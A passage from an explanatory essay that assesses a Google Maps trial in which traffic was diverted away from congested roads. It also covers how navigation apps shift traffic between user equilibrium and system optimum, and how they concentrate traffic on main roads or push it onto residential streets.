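| Speed on the targeted segments | about +2% |
| Fuel consumption rate on the targeted segments | −0.5% to −1.0% |
| Speed on all affected segments | about +0.35% |
| Speed on all affected segments in the morning and afternoon peaks | about +0.5% |

The affected segments include the roads that received the diverted traffic, so the gain on the congested roads did not just move the delay elsewhere. In Atlanta, traffic shifted from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, each taking a few extra cars. Arora and Kreidieh report that these roads maintained their speeds, so they behaved more like the long road in Example A than the one in Example B.

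The gains for one driver are small. On a half-hour trip made entirely on targeted segments, a 2 per cent higher speed saves 35 seconds, and a 0.35 per cent higher speed saves about six. Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, reports that trips in the congested areas took 0.7 per cent less time, which is 13 seconds in half an hour. Perfect routing would cut the average commute in Boston by 4.7 per cent, based on figures from Çolak and colleagues. A 0.5 per cent gain at peak times would be roughly a tenth of that, though it covers only the affected segments and not the whole city.

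Google ran the trial on its own app, chose the cities and the road segments, and evaluated the results. The method is sound, and the reported effects are modest enough to be believable, but a city should check them against its own traffic sensors before relying on them.

### How the trial fits the theory

The first drivers to move save the most, so a small programme should achieve a disproportionately large share of the possible saving. If 2 per cent of the drivers in Example A, or 120 people, move from the short road to the long one and nobody takes their place, the short road takes 29.4 minutes instead of 30, a 2 per cent increase in speed. These 120 moves are 6 per cent of those needed to reach the system optimum, and they achieve 12 per cent of the possible saving. The match with Google's 2 per cent is a coincidence, but the example shows that an effect of this size needs no unusual assumptions.

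The 120 drivers also lose very little time, because the long road is only 2 per cent slower than the short one. That difference is probably well within what most drivers would tolerate, and Google likewise chose alternatives with similar travel times. However, Arora and Kreidieh don't report how much longer the rerouted drivers took, so the trial can't be used to estimate how much travel time an app could add before its users ignored it.

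Google's placement of the penalties only partly matches the calculations for the Bay Area. Xu and colleagues found that reaching the optimum requires a large change in traffic on only 5 to 10 per cent of road segments. Most of those with too much traffic were highways, and most of those with too little were smaller main roads nearby. But the busiest and most congested roads did not need the largest cuts. Google chose its segments by their past congestion, so choosing them by external delay might save more time with the same number of diverted trips.

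The trial is weakest as evidence of what a permanent programme would achieve. If the highway became quicker for good, it could refill, and in Example A the whole gain would disappear if 120 of the 2,000 drivers on the long road switched to it. The trial includes any refilling within the day, for example by users of other apps that react to live speeds. Google's users were less likely to refill the road because the penalty applied to all of them. The trial does not include refilling by people who need weeks to notice the change, since the highway was back to normal the next day. Most commuters in Singapore kept to one route, which suggests that drivers without an app would react slowly, and they may not notice a gain of half a minute.

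The new trips that a quicker road attracts would take even longer to appear. An experiment that alternates treated and untreated days cannot detect them, so the measured gains are probably closer to the upper end of what a permanent programme would deliver. But drivers who discover a good alternative on a treated day may keep using it on untreated days, which narrows the difference between the two and makes the programme look less effective than it is.

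The trial also drew criticism from Smith (2026), who objected in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, on the conservative site RedState, that drivers had not agreed to take part. As Roepel notes, users could still pick another route on the map, but those who did not know about the penalty had no particular reason to look for one. Because the alternatives were so close in travel time, the lack of disclosure is a stronger complaint than the added minutes.

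### What ordinary navigation apps do to traffic

Outside the trial, Google Maps mostly looks for a quick route for each user. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Google researchers Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) estimated the benefit to users in Salt Lake City with a detailed traffic simulation. They first let all simulated vehicles follow routes that people had really taken. They then gave some of the vehicles the quickest route at the time of departure, matching the number of vehicles to the number of requests for directions. These vehicles saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time on average, and those whose route changed saved 12.5 per cent. Their carbon dioxide emissions fell by 1.7 and 3.4 per cent respectively.

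The simulation covered a day in December 2020, when the pandemic had reduced traffic, and its trip times were off by about a quarter at peak hours. Some of the original routes may already have come from the app. Arora and colleagues expect larger savings in heavier traffic. The size of the saving is plausible, since drivers who choose routes by habit instead of live traffic often miss the quickest one, as the differences between neighbours in Singapore suggest.

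But the simulation measured only the vehicles that received new routes, and their gain can be other drivers' loss. In Example A, the effect on the total depends on what people would have done without an app:

| Drivers on the short road, from habit | Total before the app, vehicle-minutes | Total once app users have evened out the travel times |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 205,000 | 180,000 |
| 3,000 | 165,000 | 180,000 |

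In the first row, too many people use the familiar short road, and the app helps everyone by showing some of them that the long road is quicker. In the second row, the app shows people on the long road that they could save up to five minutes by switching. Once 1,000 of them have switched, they save nothing, and the 3,000 who were already on the short road lose five minutes each. Such an app moves traffic towards the user equilibrium, whether that is better or worse than what habit produced.

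Two simulation studies suggest that navigation apps concentrate traffic when many people use them. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) describes experiments in three cities in which randomly chosen vehicles followed the recommendations of real navigation services. When most vehicles did so, they used fewer roads, in every city and with every service tested, and congestion and emissions became more concentrated. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* reports the same pattern in simplified settings without the details of a real city, so the pattern does not depend on an unusual street plan.

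The two-road model broadly predicts this, because the short road in Example A carries twice as many drivers at equilibrium as at the optimum. People who choose by habit, scenery or guesswork spread out more than people who all look for the quickest route, and some of that spread saves the group time. The simulations do not show that apps make the average trip longer, because trips can get shorter even as main roads get more crowded if the apps also steer people away from jams.

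Residents often make nearly the opposite complaint, that apps send through traffic down quiet streets. In equilibrium, this can happen without helping drivers. Suppose Example A also has a residential street that takes 28 minutes when empty and slows by a minute for every 100 cars. Few people know about it until an app shows it to everyone. Then 200 drivers use it, and it takes 30 minutes, like the other two roads. No driver's trip is shorter than before, but residents now have 200 cars an hour driving past their homes.

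A planner who minimised total travel time would still send 100 cars down that street, saving 100 vehicle-minutes out of 160,000, because the total leaves out noise, safety and air quality for residents. An app that steers traffic for the common good therefore needs limits on which roads it may use, as well as a better way of counting minutes. Google's rule that alternatives must be on similar kinds of road is one such limit, and it probably adds very little travel time.
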